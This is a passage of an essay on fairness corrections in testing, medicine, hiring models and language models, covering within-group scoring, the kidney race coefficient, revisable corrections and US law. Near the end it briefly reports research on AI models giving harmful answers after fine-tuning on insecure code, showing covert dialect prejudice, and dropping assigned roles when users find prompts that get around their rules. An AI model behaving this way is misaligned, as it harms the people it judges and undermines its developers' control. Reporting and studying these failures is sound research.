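| Linn (1973): equal shares of those who pass are good workers | Equal precision | 87% | 62% |
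| Petersen and Novick (1976): good workers pass at equal rates, and so do poor workers | Equalized odds | 85% and 45% | 50% and 17% |

The test was unfair to white carpenters by Linn's measure and unfair to Black carpenters by the other four. Linn described this measure without recommending it.

Darlington used correlations to show how far apart the definitions of fairness were. If group membership correlates 0.2 with job performance, and the test correlates 0.5 with performance, the definitions differ on how strongly the test should correlate with group membership.

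- Cleary's definition requires 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
- Thorndike's requires 0.2.
- If the test may differ between groups only because performance does, the answer is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- Demographic parity requires 0.

Oddly, under Cleary's definition, the less accurately a test predicts performance, the wider the gap it must show between groups to count as fair. If the test predicted performance perfectly, the first three answers would all be 0.2.

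In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* gave a whole issue to the subject, and research on such definitions of fairness then more or less stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell think it stopped because the field had produced many competing definitions and no way to tell when one was preferable. Petersen and Novick argued that rules about group parity could permit the discrimination they were meant to prevent. They wanted institutions to state how much they valued each outcome, including a reduction in disadvantage, and then maximise the total value. Linn and others warned that every formula contained a value judgment that its users ought to make explicit. In 2001 Cole wrote that decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness, and that the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness was.

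Many researchers turned to individual test questions instead. They called a question unbiased if people of equal ability had the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. This kind of bias was easier to study because they could use the total test score as the measure of ability and did not need data on how people later performed.

From 1985, a legal settlement required the makers of Illinois's insurance licensing exams to favour questions that Black and white candidates answered correctly at similar rates, without first matching candidates for ability. The National Academies report that the gap in scores shrank only modestly over three years. One problem was that the gaps are smallest on very easy and very hard questions, and the settlement ruled out the very hard ones.

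No new fact had refuted the fairness definitions of the 1970s. Petersen and Novick rejected equalized odds partly because they thought it required equal base rates, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it does not. There is also little sign that the psychologists' values had changed, since they disagreed in 1971 and still disagreed in 1976. Cole's definition reappeared in the Academy's 1989 report, and again in 2016, when Hardt and colleagues proposed it for machine learning under the name equal opportunity.

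### The Academy's case for keeping the adjustment

The Academy's committee concluded that a test's failings should not do the most harm to groups already burdened by past and present discrimination. It recommended that the offices keep adjusting scores so that able applicants in every group had about the same chance of a referral.

The committee's argument depended on the test being a weak predictor of job performance. The correlation between scores and supervisors' ratings averaged about 0.3, so someone at the 16th percentile on the test could be expected to reach the 38th percentile on the job. The committee also modelled a case in which the offices refer 20% of majority applicants. Ranking by raw score would refer only 4% of minority applicants. Ranking within groups would raise that to 20%, while the correlation between scores and performance would fall only from 0.22 to 0.20. If the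 test slightly overpredicted Black workers' performance, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18. That loss could matter to an employer with 10 or 20 candidates for each job.

The committee described another adjustment, which would have shrunk automatically as the test improved. Let m be the gap between the groups' average scores and r the correlation between scores and performance, with both measured in standard deviations. If the test predicts equally well for both groups, their average performance differs by rm. That difference in performance accounts for r × rm = r²m of the gap in scores. The rest is the gap between people who do the job equally well, and the adjustment adds this amount to each minority score:

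adjustment = (1 − r²) × m

With r = 0.3, the formula closes 91% of the gap, so in practice it would have differed little from within-group scoring, which closes the whole gap however good the test is. With a perfect test, the formula would add nothing. The committee still slightly preferred within-group scoring because it was easier to administer, but suggested that the formula might be easier to defend in court.

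It also found that the existing adjustment was inaccurate. The Service had calculated the percentiles from people who already had jobs, and had pooled all the jobs in a family, but the gap in average scores varied widely between jobs. When the committee set a cut-off that half of the white and other non-minority workers would pass, 55% of minority workers passed in the median job. These were reasons to recalculate the adjustment rather than abolish it.

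As a compromise, the committee proposed referring everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted score. In its example, an employer who would normally see four candidates would see six. It also wanted the offices to report each person's percentile, with the comparison group named, and their chance of being an above-average worker. An applicant in the middle of the Black group would have a 40% chance, and one in the middle of the white group would have a 50% chance.

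Gottfredson objected that the committee had counted only the errors that suited its case. She estimated the effect of raising the Black carpenters' scores until good Black carpenters passed about as often as good white carpenters. The number of good Black carpenters who failed would drop from 8 to 2, but the number of poor ones who passed would rise from 5 to 17. Only 45% of the Black carpenters who passed would be good at the job. These figures are rough because they come from 45 people and an assumed pattern of scores, but any lower cut-off lets in more poor workers as well as more good ones.

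She also accused the committee of presenting a political preference as science. She was partly right, because the committee said the unequal errors provided "scientific grounds" for adjusting scores, and counting errors cannot show whose errors matter most. But counting errors cannot justify a preference for accurate prediction either. The committee also said elsewhere in its report that the science of testing could not settle the question alone.

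### How the adjustment ended

In July 1990 the Labor Department proposed to suspend use of the test for referrals for about two years while it did more research. It received 1,523 responses, and many opposed the idea, including those from employers, apprenticeship councils and the main professional bodies for testing. The suspension never took effect because Congress acted first.

Congress had been working on a civil rights bill meant to make discrimination easier to challenge. President Bush vetoed the 1990 version, and opponents called its successor a "quota bill". According to Gottfredson, the committee's definition of fairness had entered the official record of the 1990 bill, where critics noticed it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that House Democrats added a ban on hiring quotas in May 1991, apparently to reassure colleagues who feared losing votes. The House Judiciary Committee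 had voted down a separate proposal to ban score adjustments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. But by then prominent critics of score adjustments included the chairman of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, and the bill's sponsors gave way.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it illegal to adjust people's scores on employment tests, "use different cutoff scores" or change the results in any other way because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This wording is broad enough to matter for threshold adjustment in machine learning today. The Act passed the Senate by 93 votes to 5 and the House by 381 to 38, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 238* and *Key Vote 102nd Congress > House > Vote 372*. These margins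 don't measure support for the ban itself, which was one section of a much longer law.

The Labor Department ended within-group scoring on 18 December 1991. Offices could still use the test, but most state services stopped using it for referrals, because unadjusted scores exposed them to claims of disparate impact. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*, about 600,000 applicants a year had been taking the test, and the department set aside $6 million to study how to improve it. Part of the plan was to look for assessment methods that might narrow the gaps between groups.

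### Had public opinion changed?

Opinion polls suggest that Americans' views on affirmative action had not changed. *Affirmative Action in the People's Court* (Citrin, 1995) reports that Gallup repeatedly asked Americans between 1977 and 1990 whether jobs and college places should go by "ability as determined by test scores" or by preferential treatment to make up for past discrimination. Each time, more than 80% chose ability. Citrin wanted to explain why affirmative action became an election issue in the mid-1990s, and concluded that politicians' incentives had changed much more than voters' views.

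However, Gallup's question presupposed that test scores measure ability, which was one of the disputed points. Someone who knew that the correlation between the GATB and job performance was only 0.3 might have answered differently. Small changes in wording also shifted the results a great deal. In a June 2001 poll that Crabtree describes in *The Gallup Brain*, 66% of Americans favoured quotas for racial minorities if everybody had to meet the same standards, but only 18% did if standards had to be lowered to make up for past discrimination. Support also varied with the stated reason. In a 1993 survey that Citrin cites, 45% would have required large companies to hire a certain number of Black people to make up for past discrimination, while only 25% approved of preferential hiring because a company employed too few of them.

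Support for within-group scoring could therefore rise or fall depending on how it was described. Defenders could say that it gave equally good workers equal chances, and critics could say that it gave people with lower scores the same rank as people with higher ones. The National Academies found a similar split over preferential treatment in general. Opponents thought equal opportunity meant judging each person by merit under colour-blind rules. Supporters thought it also required making up for centuries of disadvantage, since otherwise the competition would not be fair.

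The government had mostly avoided settling this disagreement in public. Swain (2001) argues in *Affirmative Action* that presidents and federal agencies were largely responsible for the shift to stronger policies, and that Congress played a smaller part. Hutchinson and Mitchell write that the Employment Service also adopted its scoring method "with no public debate".

So the history of within-group scoring is weak evidence for norm drift. Most of the new facts were reasons to repair the adjustment, and public opinion had been hostile to racial preferences before it began. The change of administration explains the legal challenge but not fully the ban, because Democrats controlled Congress in 1991. By then people had found out about the adjustment, which had lasted ten years partly because applicants and most employers did not know how it worked.

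### The race coefficient in kidney medicine

A correction can also become a fairness problem even if it was not made for the sake of fairness. Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. In 1999, US researchers published an equation that raised the estimate for Black patients by about a fifth. The Black participants in their study had better measured kidney function, on average, than white participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. The researchers suggested that differences in muscle mass might explain this. An updated equation in 2009 used a smaller multiplier, 1.159. Both adjustments were meant to make the estimates more accurate.

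A higher estimate makes a patient look healthier, which can delay treatment. In the US, an adult who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant only when the estimate is 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate would be 18 without the multiplier got 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 with it, and so gained no waiting time.

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the multiplier in 2017, and pressure on other hospitals grew during the protests against racism in 2020. In September 2021 a task force set up by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that does not use race.

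New facts explain only part of this. Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared its estimates with direct measurements of kidney function, in the same units as the cut-off of 20.

| Equation | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The typical error stayed about the same size for Black patients but changed direction, and it grew for everyone else. Accuracy alone would not have justified the switch, so values must have played a large part. Many doctors no longer accepted race, a social category, as a stand-in for biology, and they worried more about treating Black patients too late than too early. A change in who held power explains less here than it did for the job test, because the profession's established organisations made the decision.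 This makes the switch the better example of norm drift, although some doctors had objected to the multiplier well before 2020.

Replacing the equation did not give patients back the waiting time they had lost. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in July 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to identify the Black patients on their waiting lists whom the old equations had delayed, and to backdate their waiting time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients had gained an average of about two years. Hospitals needed old creatinine results to do this, and also each patient's race, because the old equations had applied the multiplier only to Black patients.

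## Which corrections are easiest to revise?

A firm that wants to revise a correction to its hiring model depends on what it has kept, just as the hospitals needed old test results to restore patients' waiting time. The amount of work depends on whether the correction encodes the fairness norm in altered labels, weights, a condition that training has to satisfy, or a cut-off score for each group.

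### Where each approach stores the norm

The table shows what the firm would have to do if its idea of fairness changed.

| Correction | Where the norm is | What to redo | What the firm needs to recover the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | Changed labels | Relabel and retrain | A list of the changed records |
| Resampling | Deleted and duplicated records | Resample and retrain | Copies of the deleted records |
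| Reweighing | A column of weights | Calculate new weights and retrain | Nothing |
| Quantile repair | Altered features | Repair again and retrain | The old values, or each person's group and each group's old distribution |
| Fair representation | New features that hide the group | Rebuild the features and retrain every model that uses them | The old features |
| Fairness constraint | A metric and a tolerance | Change the condition and retrain | A saved copy of the unconstrained model, or another training run |
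| Threshold adjustment | One cut-off per group | Choose new cut-offs | Nothing |

Threshold adjustment is the easiest to revise because the model and its scores stay the same. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, finding new cut-offs usually took a few seconds. Getting the data needed to set them can take much longer. If the firm moves from demographic parity to equal opportunity, for example, it needs to know which applicants were suitable, including those it rejected.

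Massaging is the easiest correction to make irreversible by accident. After the firm relabels 72 people in each group, group A has 372 rejections, and the file doesn't show which 72 of them were relabeled. The firm could undo the change with a list of the 144 people it relabeled. Quantile repair preserves everyone's rank within their group, so anyone who knows each group's old distribution can recover the original values, even though the method looks more destructive than massaging.

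### Do constraints age better than edited data?

A firm can reverse an edit to its training data if it keeps the raw data and a log of changes. It could also keep the edit as a short program that it runs on the raw data before each training run. Adopting a new norm would then mean changing the program, which is no harder than changing a fairness constraint, and either change requires retraining. This weakens a common argument for constraints, which is that they leave the records alone and so let the firm adopt a new norm without repairing its data.

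Constraints can take longer to revise than corrected training data. The reductions approach is much slower than ordinary training, while reweighing the data needs only a simple calculation and one ordinary training run.

The main advantage of a constraint is that the norm is written in the training code. Someone who opens the code in five years can see, for example, that acceptance rates may differ between groups by at most 5 points, and can replace that condition with equal opportunity. A file of altered labels doesn't show why they were altered. The standard reweighing formula also has no setting for equal opportunity, because it always makes group and label independent in the weighted data.

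A fairness constraint can be easy to read in the code even when its effect on the model's decisions is hard to see. *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks) describes an experiment on real admissions data from computer science. The training procedure had to equalise admission rates for men and women, but the model could not use gender when it scored an applicant, so it relied on proxies, especially the applicant's subfield. This helped applicants to subfields with many women and hurt applicants to subfields with few, including the women who applied to them. Separate cut-offs for men and women would at least have made the effect of the correction visible.

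No approach can undo a correction's effect on later records. If the firm hires under one norm for five years, its newer performance data cover only the people it hired under that norm. The original 1,000 records are not affected, but they describe an earlier population. The firm can reduce the problem by recording which model and cut-off produced each decision.

### When the categories change

Raw data and a change log are much less useful when the groups are redefined, because the raw data may not include the new distinction.

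The Office of Management and Budget decides which racial and ethnic categories US federal agencies use. Its 1977 standard had four races and a separate question about Hispanic origin. In 1997 it split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). It also began to let people choose more than one race. Its third version, *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), merged the two questions into one with seven categories. One of these, "Middle Eastern or North African", covers people whom the old standard counted as white.

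The Office had evidence that the old questions no longer worked. In the 2020 census, more than 23 million people, or 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, either gave no race or were counted only under "some other race".

Suppose group A is the 600 people the hypothetical firm recorded as white, and 60 of them would now choose the Middle Eastern or North African category. The firm hired 18 of those 60. The table shows how the original reweighing affected the group of 60.

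| People | Hired / total | Hiring rate | Rate after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A as first recorded | 300 / 600 | 50% | 38% |
| Middle Eastern or North African members of A | 18 / 60 | 30% | 21% |
| Everyone else in A | 282 / 540 | 52% | 40% |
| Group B | 80 / 400 | 20% | 38% |

Reweighing equalised the old groups but left the new one worse off than before. The new group's 18 hires lost weight because they counted as members of the advantaged group. If the firm knew who the 60 people in the new group were, it could give their hires a weight of 1.27 instead of 0.76, but its form did not collect that information.

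Statisticians use the term bridging for combining data from before and after a change of categories. The simplest method would assign people in proportion to the new group's size. If a tenth of the people once recorded as white now choose the new category, each old record counts as one tenth of a person in that category. This would give the new group 30 of the 300 hires and 30 of the 300 rejections, a hiring rate of 50%, which hides the gap that the firm needs to find. A better estimate would use names or places of birth, the kind of proxies that the program at St George's used.

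Even a person's country of origin may not settle which group they belong to. When the Census Bureau tested the new category in 2015, most people who identified as Armenian, Somali or Sudanese did not select it. Small changes to a form can also change which groups people report. The Office considered adding a note that people could report more than one group, but dropped it after tests showed that noticeably fewer people did so when the note was included.

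The effect on Afro-Latino people is less certain. In interviews, about half of those who had earlier identified as both Latino and Black selected only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question. If that happened widely, a model's Black group would shrink without any change in the population. But the Bureau's much larger test of 1.2 million homes found no significant difference in the estimated number of Afro-Latino people.

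People can also tick more than one of the seven boxes, which makes 127 combinations possible, and no firm with 1,000 records can satisfy a separate constraint for each. By default, the Office requires agencies to collect more detailed answers, such as "Lebanese" or "Egyptian", that can be grouped into the seven categories. A firm that stores the detailed answers can regroup its records if the categories change, although the detail makes it easier to identify people from small groups.

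Gender fields raise similar problems. If a form offered only "male" and "female", the file doesn't show which applicants would have chosen another answer. Once the form offers a third option, a model with one cut-off for men and another for women has no cut-off for applicants who choose that option. If five of the firm's 1,000 applicants choose it, a single decision changes the group's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, so a constraint on that rate would mostly respond to chance. The categories may also change back. The US State Department issued its first passport with an "X" gender marker in October 2021 and stopped issuing them in January 2025.

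Race categories may be moving backwards too. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) extended agencies' deadline for adopting the 2024 categories by six months, to September 2029. In May 2026 the Census Bureau decided to keep the 1997 categories for the 2027 edition of its American Community Survey, the survey Ding and colleagues used to build their census tasks. In September it proposed removing questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, as Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reported. The annual survey could still include these questions, according to Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), but it relies on the full census as a benchmark.

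Employers' reports on their employees' race and sex may also end. In July 2026 the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law voted 2–1 to advance a proposal to eliminate these reports, which cover about 50 million workers. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) describes both proposals. Neither was final by mid-November. A firm could still keep its own records, but would find it harder to compare them with the wider workforce.

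### Norms fixed in training text

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, so it absorbs the norms in that text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting risk "value-lock". Social movements often change norms by changing how people describe things. A model trained on older text will keep producing the older descriptions, and people who rely on it may spread them further.

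One example from Bender and colleagues is Wikipedia. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and went back to articles about earlier cases. A model trained before these changes would have learned from the older coverage. Movements that get little press may barely appear in the training text. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain big models often enough to keep up.

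Developers have since released new models more often than this argument assumed. But adding this year's text to the training data doesn't remove the text of earlier decades, so a retrained model may still learn mostly from text that reflects the older norm.

Text from a single year also contains many norms. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 Reddit communities. It used one language model to rewrite comments, changing only one quality at a time, such as formality, and a second model to predict how many votes each version would get. If changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the predicted votes, the community probably prefers formality. Even closely related communities differed. For example, readers of a science forum rewarded supportive comments much more than readers of its parody did. Developers could use this method to detect changing norms, although votes mostly reflect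 what the majority in a community likes.

Filtering, a form of data correction, is the most direct way to keep unwanted norms out of a model. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined its effects on C4, a large collection of English web pages whose creators had deleted every page containing any word from a list of banned words, many of them sexual. An automatic dialect detector suggested that the filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White American English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations such as "gay" or "lesbian" were among the most likely to be removed. In samples of 50, 36% of the pages mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither sexual nor offensive.

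The filter's designers wanted to remove offensive text, but a list of words cannot distinguish an insult from a minority's description of itself. Some words also shift from one use to the other over time, so a fixed list will become outdated.

Filters can skew image models as well. When OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) describes this and says OpenAI compensated by giving more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had made rarer.

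A developer can easily revise a filter if the unfiltered data still exist, but the model then has to be retrained on the new selection, which takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuning takes far less. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned versions of the language model GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers that expressed chosen positions on sensitive topics. Human raters found that the models' answers then fitted those positions better, and the effect was stronger in larger models. When a norm changes, replacing 80 answers is much easier than filtering the web data again.

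Fine-tuning may change what a model states more than how it judges people. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models similar texts in African American English and standard English. When asked to sentence a murderer on the basis of a text, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. Training on human feedback had made models' open statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed their prejudice against the dialect.

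In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight models trained to follow human values. GPT-4, for example, was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white-sounding names for supervisor jobs. These are older models, so the results don't show how much prejudice remains in the newest ones. They are still a reason for developers to test a revised model's decisions about people as well as its stated opinions.

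Fine-tuning can also change judgments that nobody meant to revise. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The original model gave no harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions, one of which asked for its opinion of women and men. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to about 20% of them.

More targeted methods, such as the constrained reward models of Choi and colleagues, may do better. But the fairness condition in these models depends on people's recorded choices, so if the norm changes, the developer also needs to collect new ones.

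A norm is easiest to revise when it is written in the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that people can tell a language model to behave as a human in a certain job would. A developer can rewrite such an instruction in a minute and restore the old one just as fast. But the model may stop following its assigned role, as happens when a user finds a prompt that gets around the rules.

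### The case for leaving a rule alone

Ease of revision also has a disadvantage, because stable rules let people plan and tell whether anything has improved. Moving the 60 people out of group A raises its hiring rate from 50% to 52% without any new hiring decisions. A firm that changed its categories or its metric every year could not tell whether its results reflected progress or the new definitions. In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget wrote that its standard had to balance consistency with the ability to adapt.

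Stability can also protect minorities from a backlash. If a firm can introduce a correction in an afternoon, a new manager can remove it just as quickly. The Office took almost two years to review its race categories and received more than 20,000 comments. But the Census Bureau dropped the result from its 2027 survey in a supplement to a routine notice, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

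The opponents of the new categories don't think they are undoing progress. The Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank, called the 2024 standard "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race". The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposes dropping the race question and says the count should be "colorblind". Anyone who wants corrections to follow changing norms has to accept that the norms may next change in a way they oppose.

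The newer norm also isn't always better. Leibo and colleagues argue that what a community finds appropriate is often arbitrary, and that social approval can sustain bad behaviour as well as good. Their argument applies to old norms too, so it doesn't justify keeping a rule just because it has lasted. The race multiplier in kidney medicine, for example, lasted two decades and made some patients wait longer for a transplant.

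A firm can avoid much of this conflict by separating how technically difficult a change is from who has the authority to make it. It can keep its raw data, detailed categories and old models, so that any correction is easy to reverse, and still require notice, reasons and a test on each group before anyone reverses one. If it destroyed the original data to make corrections hard to undo, mistaken corrections would become as hard to undo as those that protect minorities.

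### Judging the whole path

Fazelpour and colleagues think the field goes wrong by asking which final state is fair. Societies rarely reach a final state, and people can revise what they do as they learn more. They propose judging the whole path a policy leads to, including the injustices along the way. One path might reach a reasonably good result quickly, while another reaches a better one slowly. Choosing between them means weighing harm to people now against benefits to people later, and Fazelpour and colleagues offer no general formula for doing so.

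They also take into account what a firm can learn from a policy. If the hypothetical firm hires some applicants whom the model would reject, it may miss some good hires at first, but it would gain the evidence it needs to revise its correction later. A policy that looks worse on today's data can therefore be part of a better long-term plan.

Another consideration is robustness, or whether a policy still works when conditions differ from what its designers expected. Fazelpour and colleagues compare a hammer blow, which will shatter a glass almost wherever it lands, with a fingernail tap that works only in exactly the right spot. In a simulated job market by Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), only some employers aimed for demographic parity. The benefit to the disadvantaged group fell quickly as more employers ignored the rule, so 50% compliance brought less than 50% of the benefit. Other versions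 of the rule were more robust, but they tended to segregate the workforce, because disadvantaged applicants went to the employers that followed the rule and advantaged applicants to the rest.

The political theorist Jon Elster argued that nobody can predict a policy's results well enough to fine-tune it, so institutions should remove known sources of bias from their procedures and accept what follows. Fazelpour and colleagues reply that someone must still be able to overrule a bad result, which requires judging outcomes. Calling a habit of thought a bias also assumes some idea of a good decision.

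Considering a correction's effects over time matters most when the correction is meant to be temporary. Hu and Chen (2018), discussed by Fazelpour and colleagues, modelled a labour market in which a temporary policy that considers group membership can lead to equality that group-blind rules then sustain. Real labour markets may not behave this way, so a firm that hopes for this result should choose a correction it can switch off and on again. Separate cut-offs for each group suit that purpose best, if the law permits them.

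## Which corrections does the law allow?

In US hiring, the law almost certainly forbids separate cut-offs by race or sex. Congress banned them for employment tests in 1991, when it ended the Employment Service's within-group scoring. The law on reweighing and fairness constraints is less settled, because a developer can use group membership during training and leave it out of the finished model. Since April 2025, the federal government has repealed many of the rules that gave organisations a legal reason to correct their models.

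### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. The usual test is whether the person would have been treated the same if only their race or sex had been different. A true generalisation about the group is no defence. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the employer made women pay nearly 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled this illegal, since many women die younger than the average man. For the same reason, the hypothetical firm could not mark down every applicant from group B on the grounds that fewer people in that group had turned out to be suitable.

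Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court first accepted this theory in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant wins if another practice would serve the employer as well with less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it.

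The earlier model looks only at certificates and accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Group B's rate is a quarter of group A's, and guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treated a rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The firm would have to show that the job requires the certificate. If it couldn't, it would have to stop asking for one, which it could do without treating anybody differently because of their group.

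The four-fifths guideline is looser than demographic parity. With 380 places, the firm could meet it by accepting 247 people from group A (41%) and 133 from group B (33%).

The risk of a disparate-impact claim gives the firm a reason to measure each group's acceptance rate and change its model, but the ban on disparate treatment limits how it can do so.

### Where each correction uses group membership

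| Correction | When building the system | When deciding about a new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold adjustment | Yes, to choose the cut-offs | Yes, to apply the right cut-off |
| Quantile repair | Yes, to compare the groups' values | Yes, to find the applicant's rank within their group |
| Reweighing, resampling or massaging | Yes, to decide which records to change | Only if group is one of the model's features |
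| Fairness constraint | Yes, to measure the gap | Only if group is one of the model's features |
| Better label, or dropping an irrelevant feature | No, except to test the result | No |

Suppose an applicant from group A and an applicant from group B have identical features, and the ordinary model gives both a score of 0.4. With cut-offs of 0.62 for group A and 0.29 for group B, the firm rejects the first applicant and accepts the second. A reweighed model that has group as a feature leads to the same two decisions. Calling the reweighing "data correction" probably wouldn't help the firm in court, because the first applicant would have got the job if they had belonged to group B.

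If the firm deletes the group column before it trains the reweighed model, the two applicants always get the same decision. The model can then favour group B only through features that are more common in that group.

Changing the label is the safest correction on this test. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label from patients' costs to their illnesses, neither the old model nor the new one used race. They needed race only to discover the problem and check the result.

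### The ban on adjusting scores

The 1991 ban applies to "employment related tests" used by employers and by agencies that select or refer people for jobs and promotions. It has no exception for employers with good motives.

The law most obviously prohibits threshold adjustment, but its wording seems to cover quantile repair as well. An employer who repaired real test scores so that men's and women's scores had the same distribution would be altering them because of sex.

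It is less clear whether every hiring model is a "test". An online assessment that scores people's answers plainly resembles one, while a model that ranks CVs may not. Even if a model is not a test, separate cut-offs would still be disparate treatment under the rest of Title VII.

A case from Nassau County, New York, suggests that the ban allows some corrections made while building a test. The county had agreed with the Justice Department to develop a police exam with less disparate impact. It gave applicants an exam in 25 parts, studied the results, then scored only nine parts, chosen because they narrowed the racial gap and still predicted performance. In Hayden v. County of Nassau (1999), a federal appeals court found this lawful because the county scored everyone on the same nine parts in the same way. Choosing the nine parts was much like training a model under a fairness constraint.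 But the decision binds only courts in that region, and the Supreme Court has since become less tolerant of employers who act on racial gaps.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. Under the city's rules, 19 of the highest scorers were eligible for the 15 vacancies. Seventeen were white, two were Hispanic and none were Black. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, so firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment.

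In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of promotion exams because of a racial gap in scores. It held that an employer may discard results for that reason only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. New Haven had shown a large racial gap, but the Court found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

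The same opinion allows an employer to consider, before it gives a test, how to make the test fair to people of every race. The timing of a correction may therefore matter as much as the method. A firm that trains a constrained model in January and uses it on everyone who applies in March is designing a selection procedure. But if the firm scores the March applicants, dislikes the racial mix of the results, and retrains the model to score them again, it is close to doing what New Haven did.

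Justice Scalia joined the majority but added that the Court had only postponed the harder question of whether disparate-impact law itself is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The present administration says the two are incompatible.

### The Harvard ruling

On 29 June 2023, in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard, the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It reasoned that because places are limited, favouring some applicants for their race disadvantages others. It also objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure and that their programmes had no end date.

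The decision applied the Constitution and Title VI, which bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. A university that gave racial groups different cut-offs on a model's score would now have almost no defence. The decision did not interpret Title VII, so it did not directly change the law for private employers.

The Court also warned universities not to do indirectly what the ruling forbids them to do directly. Someone could use that warning against a constrained model that raises one group's share through proxies. A defender of the model could cite the case of Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, which dropped its entrance test and reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school, partly to make its intake more diverse. An appeals court upheld the policy in 2023 because it treated every applicant alike. In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined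 to hear the case, which left the policy in place without endorsing it.

### Are constraints lawful where thresholds are not?

None of these rulings concerned a machine learning model, and scholars disagree about how they apply to one.

The case for treating constraints and reweighted data more leniently is based on how they affect each applicant. If the finished model does not use group membership as an input, it applies the same rule to every applicant. The people whose records got a weight of 1.9 or 0.76 have already received their decisions, so reweighing takes nothing from them.

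The argument against fairness constraints is based on the developer's purpose. In Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court held that a neutral rule counts as intentional discrimination if the government chose it at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, and not merely in spite of that harm. A firm that imposes a constraint wants to raise group B's acceptance rate, and when the number of places is fixed, it can do this only by lowering group A's. Defenders reply that the firm aims to remove the gap between the groups and that the loss to group A is a side effect, but a court might not accept the distinction.

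In *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) gave another argument against the distinction. They showed that a model that uses the protected attribute only in training can still treat the groups differently through irrelevant proxies, as in the experiment on computer science admissions. They argued that using group membership explicitly is more accurate and more transparent. If they are right, a law that allows constraints but forbids group thresholds pushes firms towards the worse method. Cruz and Hardt's experiments give some support to that worry.

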